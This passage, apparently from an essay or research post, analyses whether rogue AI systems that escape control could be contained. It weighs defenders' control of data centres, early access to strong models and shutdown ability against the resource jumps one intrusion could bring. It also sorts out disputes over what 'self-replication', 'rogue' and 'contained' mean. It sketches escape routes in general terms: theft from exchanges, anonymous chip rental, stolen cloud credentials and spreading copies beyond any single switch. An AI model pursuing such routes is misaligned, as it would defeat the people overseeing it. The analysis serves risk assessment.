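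The companies took part voluntarily, could redact private information, and could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing. METR also wrote that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. The assessment's date is a more important limit, because it describes models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

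### Does a large majority make the world safe?

A rogue AI system's small size is weaker evidence of safety than people often assume, because one intrusion can greatly increase its resources. If the system controls a thousandth of the world's AI chips and defenders control the rest, defenders have far more resources for finding and removing it. But the system only has to get past one victim's defences, and the defenders' combined resources may not be protecting that victim. The larger the defenders' majority, the more potential victims the system has. Binance had more money and staff than most organisations, but its attackers needed only to reach one signing service.

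If a rogue system gets rich by robbing exchanges, its honest opponents can't catch up by doing the same, which Christiano's strategy-stealing premise would require. They have to prevent the theft, limit its size or make the proceeds useless.

The defenders' main advantage is their control of computing. Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres, most of them in the United States, hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. A rogue system seeking a large share of the world's computing therefore has to get it from a small number of operators, who can refuse to sell and can switch off what they own. This limits how much a single compromise can gain, provided that no one credential controls a large part of any operator's chips. The limit may weaken over time, because smaller countries are acquiring chips rapidly and smugglers move some chips without records.

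Defenders also get strong models early. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, which gave it to a few major technology companies so they could secure their software (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, 2026). In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

How much a lead helps defenders depends on what they do with it. If a flaw affects 50,000 machines and owners fix half of the remaining ones every two months, 6,250 are still vulnerable after six months. That lead cuts the attacker's potential reach to an eighth, which is a large improvement, but the attacker's resources could still jump. Early access also helps defenders only if the model works for them. If the misaligned system is the newest model inside an AI company, the attacker has the lead, because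 it has the strongest abilities before anyone outside does.

Defenders' third advantage is that they can turn machines off. METR's findings support this for a company's own data centres, where the defender controls the building and the power supply. Air and colleagues are more pessimistic about copies that have escaped, because each runs independently and no single switch stops them all. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme measures against such a system, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, but doubts that even these would be enough. These positions are compatible, because copies that are easy to stop in one company's buildings could become very hard to stop after they spread to machines with hundreds of owners in many countries.

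The Binance thieves took most of their money in 20 minutes, but an AI system with the same money would still have to rent chips and install copies of itself. That would give defenders some time that the exchanges did not have, and suppliers could see the system's orders. If the containment threshold is a number of running copies, a sudden gain in money would not cross it at once, and a growth-rate model can describe the gradual growth that follows reasonably well. If the threshold is control of the tools that defenders use to find and stop rogue agents, a single compromise could cross it immediately, without a purchase that anyone could notice.

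### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some apparent disagreements about whether AI systems could self-replicate in early 2026 come from different definitions of self-replication. Air and colleagues require a model to break into a machine, install a complete working system and produce copies that can repeat the process. They cite an earlier experiment with a 70% success rate, but in that experiment the researchers gave the model access to the second machine from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasises identity checks, which matter only if a system rents its computers rather than stealing them.

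"Rogue" also has several meanings. METR's definition covers agents running without permission on their own company's chips, even if they never run anywhere else. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to fund and sustain itself without continuing human participation, which would include one launched openly and legally. An agent's ability to support itself is therefore separate from whether it is misaligned.

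The word "contained" causes the most confusion because it can mean either that a rogue population stays small or that defenders can remove it. A population that survives for years on a few hundred chips meets only the first definition. Many of those who argue over whether the world could shut rogue systems out of computing hardware agree that such a population would stay small and be hard to remove.

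Other disagreements are about facts that better evidence could settle, such as how many servers with suitable chips a model could break into, how many suppliers would rent chips to an anonymous customer, and how quickly a cloud company would notice a stolen account. The most important question for judging jumps in resources is how many chips a single credential can control at the largest operators. One compromise cannot bring a small rogue system close to parity if a credential controls only a few hundred chips. But if it controls a whole data centre, defenders can learn very little from how many chips the system held the day before.
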